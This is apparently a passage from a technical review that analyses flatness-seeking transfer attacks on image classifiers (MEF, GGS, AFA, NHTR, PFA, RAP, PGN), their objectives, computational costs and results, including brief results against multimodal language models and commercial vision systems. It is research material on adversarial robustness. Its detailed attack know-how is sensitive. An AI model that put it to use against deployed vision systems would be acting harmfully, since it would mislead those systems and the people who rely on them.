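Because the gradients are saved, the shift adds almost no computation. In v1's tests, NCS transferred better than PGN with half the computation. But in an independent 2025 comparison with the same radii and number of neighbours, NCS trailed PGN by between 0.6 and 8.2 points on average, depending on the surrogate.

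The standard deviation has almost no effect on the attack. Its coefficient $\lambda$ is about 0.0006, so a neighbour whose loss is one standard deviation above average counts 0.06% less than it otherwise would. In practice NCS maximises the average loss at the shifted neighbours, and v2 drops the deviation term.

According to v1, RAP and PGN are special cases of NCS. The claim about RAP requires a single neighbour and a shift radius equal to the sampling radius. But with those settings, NCS searches around a random neighbour, while RAP searches around the adversarial example. If the example is at 0, the neighbour is at 1 and both radii are 1, NCS searches from 0 to 2 and RAP from −1 to 1. The two objectives match only if the attacker also turns off the random sampling.

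The claim about PGN holds approximately when there is no shift and the sampling radius $\xi$ is small. The loss is then nearly linear, and uniform noise on every pixel gives it a standard deviation of

$$\sigma(J)\approx\frac{\xi}{\sqrt3}\,\|\nabla J(x^{adv},y)\|_2$$

Penalising the deviation therefore penalises the gradient norm. The attacks themselves use sampling radii of 32 and 48, where this approximation is poor.

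### From NCS to Maximin Expected Flatness

MEF replaces the mean and standard deviation with the lowest average loss in any small region nearby:

$$\max_{x^{adv}}\;\min_{\|c-x^{adv}\|_\infty\le32}\;\mathbb{E}_{\|x'-c\|_\infty\le2.4}\,J(x',y)$$

Qiu and colleagues argue in version 2 of their paper that a worst-case search gives too much weight to isolated low points, while plain averaging settles too early on one direction. The similarity between gradients at successive steps was 0.10 for RAP and 0.25 for PGN, which they class as worst-case methods, compared with 0.38 for FEM and 0.88 for TPA. MEF is meant to balance the two approaches by averaging within each region and searching for the region with the lowest average.

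The objective has the same problem as RAP's, because its search radius of 32 always includes the clean image. MEF avoids this by drawing 20 random centres and shifting each once by 2.4 per pixel.

That shift does not clearly move towards lower loss either. As printed, the algorithms in both versions move each neighbour up its latest saved gradient and down the one before, and v2 also uses older gradients. A simpler rule in v1 does move down the latest gradient, as the objective requires, but its perturbations transferred less well. In v2, properly minimising the loss around each neighbour with one to four extra gradient steps also did worse. On 100 images, the variants that reused gradients reached success rates of 90% to 98% within ten steps, while those with a proper search reached 84% to 90% after 100 steps. The gain therefore seems to come from how the shift spreads out the samples rather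 than from finding the worst region.

With ten steps, MEF's average success rate on ordinary networks was 89.9%, 1.8 percentage points above PGN's, with half the computation. With 20 steps, which take as much computation as PGN, it was 94.8%, 6.7 points above PGN's. The abstract reports leads of 4 and 8 points, which are closer to the leads on defended networks (4.9 and 8.4 points, calculated from the individual scores).

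The theory in v2 gives less support to the attack than its authors suggest. It limits the difference between the target's loss $J_t$ and the surrogate's loss $J_s$ on an adversarial example:

$$|J_t(x+\delta)-J_s(x+\delta)|\le\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{\|\delta\|^n}{n!}\big[R_n^s(x)+C_n(x)+R_n^t(x)\big]$$

$R_n^s$ and $R_n^t$ measure how much the $n$th derivative of each network's loss varies around $x$, and $C_n$ measures how much the two networks' derivatives differ. But $x$ is the clean image, so finding a flatter adversarial example on a fixed surrogate does not change the bound. The proof also uses an infinite Taylor series, which does not describe a ReLU network beyond the nearest kink in its loss.

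Qiu and colleagues conclude that the $n=0$ term, which concerns the loss itself, matters most because $\|\delta\|$ is far below 1. The change to each pixel is that small, but the whole perturbation can have a length of about 32, in which case the factor $\|\delta\|^n/n!$ keeps growing until $n$ is about 32. Qiu and colleagues also call flatness necessary and sufficient for better transfer in practice, but an upper bound cannot establish that.

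### Sampling uphill

Gradient-guided sampling (GGS), the attack that Niu and colleagues proposed, deliberately samples where the loss should be higher. Within each attack step, it computes 20 gradients in sequence. The point for the $i$th gradient is

$$\hat x_i=x_t+|p_i|\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{i-1})$$

where $g_{i-1}$ is the previous gradient and each entry of $p_i$ is drawn at random between −32 and 32. Every pixel therefore moves in the direction that the previous gradient suggests will raise the loss, but by a random amount. The average movement is 16, as large as the whole perturbation budget. GGS then averages the 20 gradients and updates the image as MI-FGSM does.

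This method keeps the peak high by steering the samples towards high loss, and it needs no flatness penalty. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Niu and colleagues compared it with two alternatives that also compute 20 gradients per step:

| Sampling method | Surrogate (%) | Eight unseen networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random neighbours | 97.3 | 63.7 |
| Uphill along the sum of all previous gradients | 97.5 | 58.8 |
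| Uphill along the latest gradient (GGS) | 99.3 | 79.9 |

The compared attacks use the same amount of computation and differ only in where they sample. GGS gains 16 points over random sampling. Following the sum of all previous gradients does worse than random sampling, apparently because the early gradients fix the direction, making later samples too similar.

GGS also beat PGN with half as many gradient evaluations. Its average lead on unseen networks was 6.2 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 6.9 with Inception-v3 and 8.9 with ViT-B. In targeted attacks from ResNet-50, GGS succeeded on unseen networks 8.5% of the time on average, compared with 1.5% for PGN. GGS was also the stronger attack on five multimodal language models, which correctly classified an average of 79.2% of clean images, 56.8% of PGN's images and 47.5% of GGS's.

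The usual account of flatness does not easily explain these results, because taking gradients uphill should lead to steeper regions, as with the Nesterov attack. Niu and colleagues nevertheless found that the loss surfaces around GGS's examples were flat along random directions, perhaps because the wide random movements smooth out small fluctuations in the surrogate's loss.

### Deceptive flatness

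Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that one measure of flatness is not enough. They use "deceptive flatness" for places where the loss looks flat around the adversarial example but has sharp features close by, and say that a gradient penalty such as PGN's can lead an attack there. Their remedy combines the worst-case loss drop $\Psi_0$ with the largest nearby gradient, multiplied by the radius:

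$$\Psi=\beta\,\Psi_0+(1-\beta)\,\Psi_1,\qquad \Psi_1=\rho\max_{\|n\|_2\le\rho}\|\nabla J(x+n,y)\|_2$$

Within a distance $\rho$, the loss cannot fall by more than $\rho$ times the steepest slope, so the loss drop $\Psi_0$ is never larger than the gradient term $\Psi_1$. For $-2x^2$ around $x=0$ with a radius of 0.5, $\Psi_0$ is 0.5 and $\Psi_1$ is 1. If the gradient is small everywhere in the neighbourhood, the loss cannot change sharply there. Deceptive flatness must therefore come from checking too few points or too small a radius, and adding another measure does not by itself solve either problem.

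The Adversarial Flatness Attack (AFA) built on this measure computes four gradients for each of 20 neighbours. Here $\alpha$ is a short distance:

1. Compute $g_0$ at the neighbour $x_0$.
2. Move $\alpha$ downhill from $x_0$ and compute $g_1$.
3. Return to $x_0$, move $\alpha$ against $g_1-g_0$ to reach a point $x_2$, and compute $g_2$.
4. Move $\alpha$ downhill from $x_2$ and compute $g_3$.

The derivation gives the direction $g_0+\lambda[\beta(g_1-g_0)+(1-\beta)(g_3-g_2)]$. Zhang and colleagues found that the average of this combined gradient became negative after the seventh step. They took this as a sign that the attack had stopped increasing the loss, and added $g_1+g_2+g_3$ to the direction. The change greatly improved transfer, but a negative gradient at a pixel only means that darkening the pixel would increase the loss, not that the attack is reducing it.

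With $\lambda=0.0032$ and $\beta=0.5$, the flatness terms in AFA have almost no influence. The four gradients have weights of 0.9984, 1.0016, 0.9984 and 1.0016, so AFA is very nearly a plain average of them. The first two gradients form PGN's update at $x_0$, and the other two form the same update at $x_2$.

AFA beat PGN by an average of 4.1 points on ordinary networks, but used twice as many gradient evaluations. In an ablation with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, average success on six targets was 58.5% with random neighbours alone, 67.5% with the extra gradients, and 69.0% with both the extra gradients and a modified sampling rule. As printed, that rule also shifts the neighbours uphill, along the gradients already computed in the same step. The version with random neighbours alone used only a quarter as many gradients. The extra computation may explain some of the difference, but probably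 not all, because AFA gained little from using more than about 13 neighbours.

### The sign of the curvature

A flatness measure based on curvature must account for curvature being negative at a peak. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (Long, Tian and colleagues, ICCV 2025) starts with the objective $J-\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, but reverses the sign and maximises $J+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$. The trace is −4 at the top of $-2x^2$ and −40 at the top of the much sharper $-20x^2$, so subtracting it would reward the sharper peak.

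To avoid computing the Hessian, they started from an estimate of its trace based on random directions $v$:

$$\mathrm{tr}(H)=\mathbb{E}_v\big[v^\top Hv\big],\qquad v^\top Hv\approx\frac{J(x+hv)+J(x-hv)-2J(x)}{h^2}$$

They then replaced the random directions with the gradient direction, where they expected the curvature to be high. The attack, called NHTR, therefore controls the curvature in one direction at each sampled point, not the whole trace. With the constants absorbed into a weight $\delta$, its objective for a neighbour $x'$ is

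$$\delta J(x')+\frac{1-\delta}{2}\big[J(x'+hv)+J(x'-hv)\big]$$

NHTR raises the loss at the neighbour and at a point on either side of it. The best value of $\delta$ was 0.3, which gives the three points weights of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35, close to a plain average. Like MEF, NHTR preserves the height of the peak by raising the surrounding loss directly.

Long and colleagues say that the trace is consistently negative near a maximum. In a ReLU classifier trained with cross-entropy, however, the exact trace cannot be negative within a region where the same units remain active. A peak can form only at a kink between such regions or at the edge of the perturbation budget. A finite difference can span several kinks and give a negative value, so the measured curvature depends on the distance $h$. On Inception-v3, Long and colleagues report traces of −12.5 for RAP, −9.3 for PGN and −5.2 for NHTR, which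 probably describe the surface at the scale of the measurement.

NHTR outperformed PGN by an average of 5.6 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, 5.8 with Inception-v4, 9.5 with ResNet-101 and 4.9 with ViT-B. It computes three gradients per neighbour where PGN computes two, and took 33.3 seconds for ten images compared with PGN's 21.1.

The sign problem also affects an attack from a 2024 CVPR workshop. Ye, Xu and colleagues, in *Sharpness-Aware Optimization for Real-World Adversarial Attacks for Diverse Compute Platforms*, started from the same gradient norm penalty as GNP. They objected that GNP checks flatness only along the gradient, so they replaced its uphill point with the average over $k$ random directions $\eta_i$:

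$$\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{r}\Big)\nabla J(x)-\frac{\lambda}{r}\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\nabla J\Big(x+r\frac{\eta_i}{\|\eta_i\|}\Big)$$

In random directions the first-order changes in the loss cancel on average, which removes the gradient norm penalty. For an image with $d$ pixel values, what remains is approximately the gradient of

$$J-\frac{\lambda r}{2d}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

This correction has the sign that Long and colleagues found counterproductive. With $r=\lambda=0.5$, the objective is $2J(x)$ minus the average loss at a distance of 0.5. It equals 0.5 at the top of $-2x^2$ and 5 at the top of $-20x^2$, so the attack favours the sharper peak. The correction subtracts the neighbours' average gradient, whereas variance tuning adds it.

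Ye and colleagues nonetheless report that transfer improved by 7.29% to 32.41%, depending on the surrogate and target. Subtracting the trace does favour a straighter slope away from a peak, where curvature can be positive, and this may account for some of the gain. They compared the attack with GNP and four other baselines but not with PGN.

### Flatness along a path

Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, argue that an attack can flatten the lowest point nearby and still leave the route to it uneven. Their Path Flatness Attack (PFA) raises the average loss along that route:

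$$S(x)=\int_0^1J\Big(x-s\rho\frac{\nabla J(x)}{\|\nabla J(x)\|},\,y\Big)ds$$

For each random neighbour, PFA approximates the integral from five evenly spaced points and maximises $(1-\gamma)J+\gamma S$, where $\gamma$ sets the weight on the path. With one point instead of five, this is PGN's update. Maximising the integral favours a high average loss along the path, which helps keep the peak high, but the integral does not measure how much the loss varies. For example, a path whose loss alternates evenly between 0 and 2 scores the same as one whose loss is always 1.

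PFA's average lead over PGN was 1.6 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, 1.1 with ResNet-50 and 0.8 with DenseNet-121. These averages include the surrogate itself, and excluding it raises them slightly. Such small gains do not support Tao and colleagues' claim that uneven paths are the primary cause of poor transfer. PFA also computes six gradients per neighbour, three times as many as PGN.

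Apart from Ye and colleagues' attack, all these methods add up gradients with positive weights. They differ mainly in where they compute them:

| Attack | Points around each neighbour | Gradients per neighbour | Average lead over PGN on unseen ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGN | The neighbour and one point downhill | 2 | – |
| MEF, 10 steps | One shifted point | 1 | 0.8 to 3.0 |
| NHTR | The neighbour, one point uphill and one downhill | 3 | 4.9 to 9.5 |
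| AFA | The neighbour and three nearby points | 4 | 2.4 to 5.8 |

Each range covers the surrogates in one paper. The papers use different targets, so the ranges cannot be used to rank the attacks, but they show that computing more gradients per neighbour need not bring a larger gain. GGS, which computes one gradient at each sampled point, led PGN by at least six points on a set of targets that also included defended networks, while PFA, with six gradients, gained less than two points.

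## How flatness-seeking attacks compare with standard ones at equal cost

Papers on flatness-seeking attacks usually compare them with attacks that use much less computation. When the amounts of computation are closer, most of the advantage seems to come from averaging gradients over random neighbours, which requires no flatness term. The flatness term itself adds roughly one to seven percentage points. RAP is an exception, at least in targeted attacks, where it outperforms methods that use more gradient evaluations when its search starts late.

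### Gradient evaluations per image

With the published settings, MI computes one gradient at each of its ten steps. EMI computes 11 per step, and VMI computes 21, one at the current image and one at each of 20 neighbours. PGN computes two gradients for each of 20 neighbours. RAP runs for 400 steps and adds an inner search of $T$ steps to the last 300, so its total is

$$400+300\,T$$

This gives 2,800 evaluations with eight inner steps and 3,400 with ten. Qin and colleagues used eight for a radius of 16. Ge and colleagues list ten in their settings for RAP but mention eight elsewhere. Their timings fit eight better, because RAP took 6.9 times as long as PGN, and 2,800 evaluations is seven times PGN's 400.

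The next table lists the computation each attack needs and its average success rate in Ge and colleagues' tests. The researchers used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and targeted three ordinary networks and three ensemble adversarially trained ones.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Flatness term | Average success on six unseen networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 10 | No | 33.6 |
| NI | 10 | No | 39.2 |
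| DI | 10 | No | 47.0 |
| MI with gradient norm penalty | 20 | Yes | 37.7 |
| EMI | 110 | No | 52.0 |
| VMI | 210 | No | 53.1 |
| PGN | 400 | Yes | 72.8 |
| RAP | 2,800 or 3,400 | Yes | 63.4 |

Among the attacks that need the least computation, the gradient norm penalty is inefficient. It raises MI's average by about four points but doubles the computation. NI gains more by moving the point where it computes its single gradient, and DI gains over 13 points by randomly resizing the image, neither of which requires an extra gradient.

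Among the later attacks, NCS uses 200 evaluations, PFA 300 and TPA 420. These counts don't show how much of the work can run in parallel. An attacker can compute the gradients at VMI's 20 neighbours simultaneously, but RAP's inner steps must run one after another.

### Which comparisons match

PGN uses 40 times as many evaluations as MI, but running MI for longer would not make it transfer as well as PGN. In Qin and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI transferred no better after 400 steps than after ten. Extra gradients help only if the attacker computes them at other points, such as neighbouring ones. VMI and EMI do this, so they are better comparisons for PGN.

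PGN still uses about twice as many evaluations as VMI. However, Ge and colleagues found that PGN's success on ordinary networks rose quickly up to 12 neighbours and only slightly after that. With 12 neighbours, PGN would need 240 evaluations, close to VMI's 210. Since PGN led VMI by 16 points on Inception-v4, its extra evaluations probably explain little of that lead.

PGN's lead over RAP needs no such allowance, because RAP had at least seven times the budget.

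The RAP paper's untargeted comparisons are much less equal in compute. Qin and colleagues gave every attack 400 outer steps, so plain RAP used nine times as many gradients as the attack it was added to. RAP also starts slowly. From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, MI with RAP reached a 58.7% success rate after 100 steps, or 900 gradient evaluations, while MI alone had reached 53.2% after ten evaluations.

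Targeted attacks make better use of a long run, and Qin and colleagues report enough intermediate results to compare success at different costs. These rates are for the combination of MI, TI and DI, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Added to MI, TI and DI | Steps | Gradient evaluations | DenseNet-121 (%) | Inception-v3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 66.9 | 7.9 |
| Nothing | 400 | 400 | 74.9 | 10.9 |
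| RAP | 100 | 900 | 56.7 | 12.7 |
| RAP | 200 | 1,800 | 71.2 | 22.3 |
| RAP | 400 | 3,600 | 78.2 | 28.3 |
| RAP with late start | 200 | 1,000 | 85.2 | 26.8 |
| RAP with late start | 400 | 2,800 | 88.5 | 33.2 |
| Average over ten random resizings | 400 | 4,000 | 76.9 | 11.2 |

On DenseNet-121, plain RAP succeeds less often with 1,800 evaluations than the ordinary attack does with 400. With a late start and 1,000 evaluations, RAP beats the ordinary attack by about ten points on DenseNet-121 and 16 on Inception-v3. Nobody ran the ordinary attack for 1,000 steps, but its success rate had almost levelled off by 400.

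The last row, averaging over resizings, is the closest to a control that matches plain RAP's computation. It used slightly more computation than RAP and did worse on both targets, by 1 point on DenseNet-121 and 17 on Inception-v3. Qin and colleagues also tried variance tuning, which would take 8,400 evaluations over 400 steps with its usual 20 neighbours. RAP with a late start beat it by 6.7 points on average in targeted attacks and by about two in untargeted ones.

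Neighbourhood averaging cannot explain these results, because RAP uses its inner gradients only to choose a point, then takes a single gradient there for the outer step. Choosing that point carefully was clearly worth the computation, but the results do not prove that flatness is responsible, because RAP's radius is too large for the search to solve its stated problem exactly.

Chen and colleagues, unusually, tested the Common Weakness Attack (CWA) at several iteration counts, because each of its iterations takes twice as much computation as one of MI's. Averaged over all 31 targets, five iterations of CWA succeeded more often than any other attack did at any iteration count tested. Five iterations of CWA take the same computation as ten of MI, so CWA beat ten-iteration MI without using more computation.

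This comparison is a fair test of CWA but not of flatness, because nearly all of CWA's gain with these surrogates came from stepping along each surrogate's gradient in turn, which by itself takes the same compute as MI. A plot of the SAM step alone against MI with twice as many iterations would have been more informative.

### Averaging and the flatness term

At $\delta=0$, PGN has no gradient penalty and only averages over neighbours. Ge and colleagues plotted attack success against $\delta$ and found that it rose as $\delta$ increased to 0.5, but they give no numbers for $\delta=0$.

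Their test with a much smaller step between the paired gradients gives a good estimate, because it nearly removes the penalty but keeps the averaging:

| Target | PGN (%) | PGN with almost no penalty (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 91.6 | 85.3 | 6.3 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 90.6 | 85.0 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 89.1 | 82.4 | 6.7 |

The penalty added about six points on each target. On the first two, PGN beat MI by more than 40 points, so the penalty accounts for roughly a seventh of PGN's lead. The ResNet-101 scores are less certain, because the same attack reached only 81.2% on that network in the main test.

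Without the penalty, the attack needs only 20 gradients per step instead of 40. An attacker could use the other 20 to sample more neighbours, but success on ordinary networks hardly improved beyond 12 neighbours, so the second gradient in each pair probably raises success more than another random neighbour would. Ge and colleagues did not make that comparison directly, and they did not report this test for defended networks, where sampling matters more.

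PGN samples over a distance of three times the perturbation budget, while VMI uses one and a half times. Tao and colleagues removed this difference when they re-ran both attacks with five neighbours and VMI's radius. Three of their targets, all ensemble adversarially trained, also appear in the PGN paper with the same surrogate, Inception-v3. The suffixes "ens3" and "ens4" distinguish two versions of the defended Inception-v3:

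| Target | VMI, published settings | PGN, published settings | VMI, equal sampling | PGN, equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (ens3) | 41.6 | 64.6 | 39.7 | 42.8 |
| Inception-v3 (ens4) | 41.6 | 65.6 | 39.0 | 43.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 25.0 | 45.3 | 23.6 | 25.5 |

PGN's lead fell from 20–24 points to 2–4. The two papers' different images are unlikely to explain this, since VMI's scores barely changed. Both attacks used a quarter as many neighbours as before, but only PGN's radius was halved. On these networks, most of PGN's advantage seems to have come from how widely it samples. This agrees with Ge and colleagues' finding that success on defended networks was still rising at three times the budget.

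PFA allows a similar check. It adds the average loss along a downhill path from each neighbour, with a weight that Tao and colleagues call $\gamma$. Success was lower at $\gamma=0$, where the attack uses only the neighbours' own gradients, than at 0.1 or 0.2, which were the best values on most targets. Larger weights made the attack worse.

PFA computes five of every six gradients along the path, but at the chosen weight of 0.1, these gradients together make up only a tenth of the update. With five neighbours, PFA uses 300 evaluations, which is enough for 30 neighbours without paths. Tao and colleagues found that extra neighbours kept helping up to about 25, but they did not test whether 30 neighbours without paths would beat five with paths.

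The position of the neighbours can matter more than any of these terms, as Niu and colleagues' large gain from sampling uphill showed.

### Re-runs in later papers

Tao and colleagues also rechecked several earlier attacks, using the same sampling distance and the same numbers of steps and neighbours for each. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 16. The paper's average success rates include the surrogate, which nearly every attack fools. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, these averages are 41.1% for MI, 54.3% for VMI, 55.7% for GRA and 60.0% for PGN. The averages below cover only the eight unseen networks.

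| Attack | Gradient evaluations | From Inception-v3 (%) | From ResNet-50 (%) | From DenseNet-121 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 10 | 33.7 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| NI | 10 | 36.9 | 58.1 | 63.4 |
| VMI | 60 | 48.6 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| GRA | about 60 | 50.2 | 78.1 | 81.9 |
| PGN | 100 | 55.0 | 79.6 | 83.3 |
| TPA | 110 | 51.3 | 76.8 | 82.1 |
| PFA | 300 | 56.8 | 80.9 | 84.2 |

GRA, which averages over random neighbours and has no flatness term, scores 16 to 21 points higher than MI. PGN scores another five points higher when the surrogate is Inception-v3, but less than two points higher with the other surrogates, and it needs somewhat more computation.

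TPA, misprinted as "TAP" in two of the paper's tables, ranks below PGN with all three surrogates, again doing worse than Fan and colleagues reported. As in Qiu and colleagues' test, TPA ran for only half its published number of steps, and here it also used half its usual number of neighbours.

TPA was less effective than PGN even on the networks used to craft its perturbations. When ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 were used together, TPA fooled them 89.9% and 87.4% of the time, while PGN fooled both at least 99% of the time. This fits the suspicion that TPA's heavy penalty keeps the loss too low. Despite its low averages, TPA fooled the Swin transformer more often than any other attack, 79.6% of the time, when the perturbations were crafted on DenseNet-121.

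RAP's ranking varies even more. RAP beat VMI by an average of about two points in Qin and colleagues' untargeted tests, where both attacks built on MI, TI and DI, and by ten in Ge and colleagues' tests. Qiu and colleagues found the two attacks nearly equal. In Chen and colleagues' test with four ResNet surrogates, RAP trailed VMI by almost ten points across 15 ordinary networks.

The number of steps may explain part of this disagreement. Chen and colleagues set it to ten but also say that they used each rival attack's published settings, so it is unclear how many steps RAP ran for. If it ran for only ten, it would have stopped while it was still doing worse than MI.

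All these re-runs come from papers that introduce a competing attack, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than to find the best settings for someone else's. Using the same number of neighbours for every attack makes their computation easier to compare, but it can suit one attack better than another, as PGN's results on defended networks show.

### Transformers and defended networks

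Flatness-seeking attacks have some of their largest published leads on vision transformers. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Ge and colleagues measured average success rates on four transformers of 20.7% for MI, 36.1% for VMI, 44.5% for RAP and 57.0% for PGN. PGN led VMI by 16 percentage points on ViT and 24 on Swin. When Tao and colleagues gave PGN and VMI the same neighbours, PGN's leads were 9 and 7 points. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PGN beat GRA by only 1 point on ViT and 3 on Swin.

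Chen and colleagues' tests of MI-SAM, which adds SAM's downhill step to MI, separate flatness from averaging more cleanly, because MI-SAM samples no random neighbours. Here the surrogates are four ordinary ResNets, and the costs are per surrogate:

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-S | Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarially trained | ResNet-50, adversarially trained |
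|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 58.7 | 37.0 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 35.9 |
| MI | 10 | 81.6 | 52.9 | 60.3 | 38.6 | 34.1 |
| DI | 10 | 91.8 | 64.3 | 72.4 | 51.1 | 35.1 |
| MI-SAM | 20 | 88.1 | 61.9 | 70.8 | 39.9 | 36.1 |
| VMI | 210 | 94.1 | 81.7 | 83.8 | 66.7 | 41.3 |

MI-SAM clearly improves on MI for ordinary targets, but DI, with half as many gradients as MI-SAM, does slightly better on the first three networks and much better on the fourth. VMI is far ahead on the transformers but uses about ten times as much compute as MI-SAM. A large gain on transformers therefore does not require a flatness term, though it may require gradients from many neighbouring points.

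On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, however, FGSM does as well with one gradient as MI-SAM does with 20. On that model and five other adversarially trained targets in Chen and colleagues' test, two of them transformers, FGSM either beat MI-SAM or came within 0.2 points of it. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, so every rate probably includes some images the model would have misclassified anyway, and the attacks may achieve even less than the rates suggest.

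Against adversarially trained targets, the choice of surrogate matters far more than the search for flatness. Chen and colleagues made large gains on these targets only when two of the surrogates were also adversarially trained.

Purification can reverse the usual ranking of attacks. Chen and colleagues' targets included a ResNet-50 behind a separate network that tries to remove perturbations before classification. With the four ResNet surrogates, plain I-FGSM fooled this target 90.4% of the time, MI 77.0%, MI-SAM 68.8% and RAP only 25.1%. I-FGSM also beat the other three when the surrogates were mostly Inception networks, though all the rates were much lower. Perhaps the purifier detects the larger, steadier perturbations that momentum produces. That would fit another of their tests, in which SAM without momentum succeeded 92.4% of the time against the same defence.

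In 2022 and 2023, tests on commercial vision systems also favoured attacks with a flatness-seeking step over the same attacks without one.

### Small perturbation budgets

Most of these results allow each pixel to change by 16. Chen and colleagues repeated their main test, with all six surrogates, at a budget of 4. The averages below cover their 16 ordinary targets, and the costs assume each attack's published settings:

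| Attack | Gradient evaluations per surrogate | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MI | 10 | 52.4 |
| DI | 10 | 62.4 |
| MI-SAM | 20 | 59.2 |
| VMI | 210 | 60.1 |
| RAP | 2,800 | 44.4 |

MI-SAM scores within a point of VMI while using less than a tenth of the gradients, the best result in these comparisons for a flatness-seeking step that uses few gradients. DI, with ten evaluations, still beats both. Neither paper reporting these low-compute results combines DI with a single SAM step, although Qin and colleagues found that random resizing and RAP worked well together.

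RAP does worse than MI here, and also in a later paper's re-run on nine transformers. At its published radius of 16, the inner search would reach four times as far as the perturbation. It could then cancel the whole perturbation and continue well past the clean image, so the gradient it finds may have little to do with the adversarial example. If so, RAP's radius has to shrink with the budget.

At this budget, the differences almost disappear on adversarially trained targets. On a robust ResNet-18, the success rate was 39.0% for MI, 39.1% for VMI, 39.5% for MI-SAM and 39.6% for RAP. FGSM reached 38.3% with one gradient computation.
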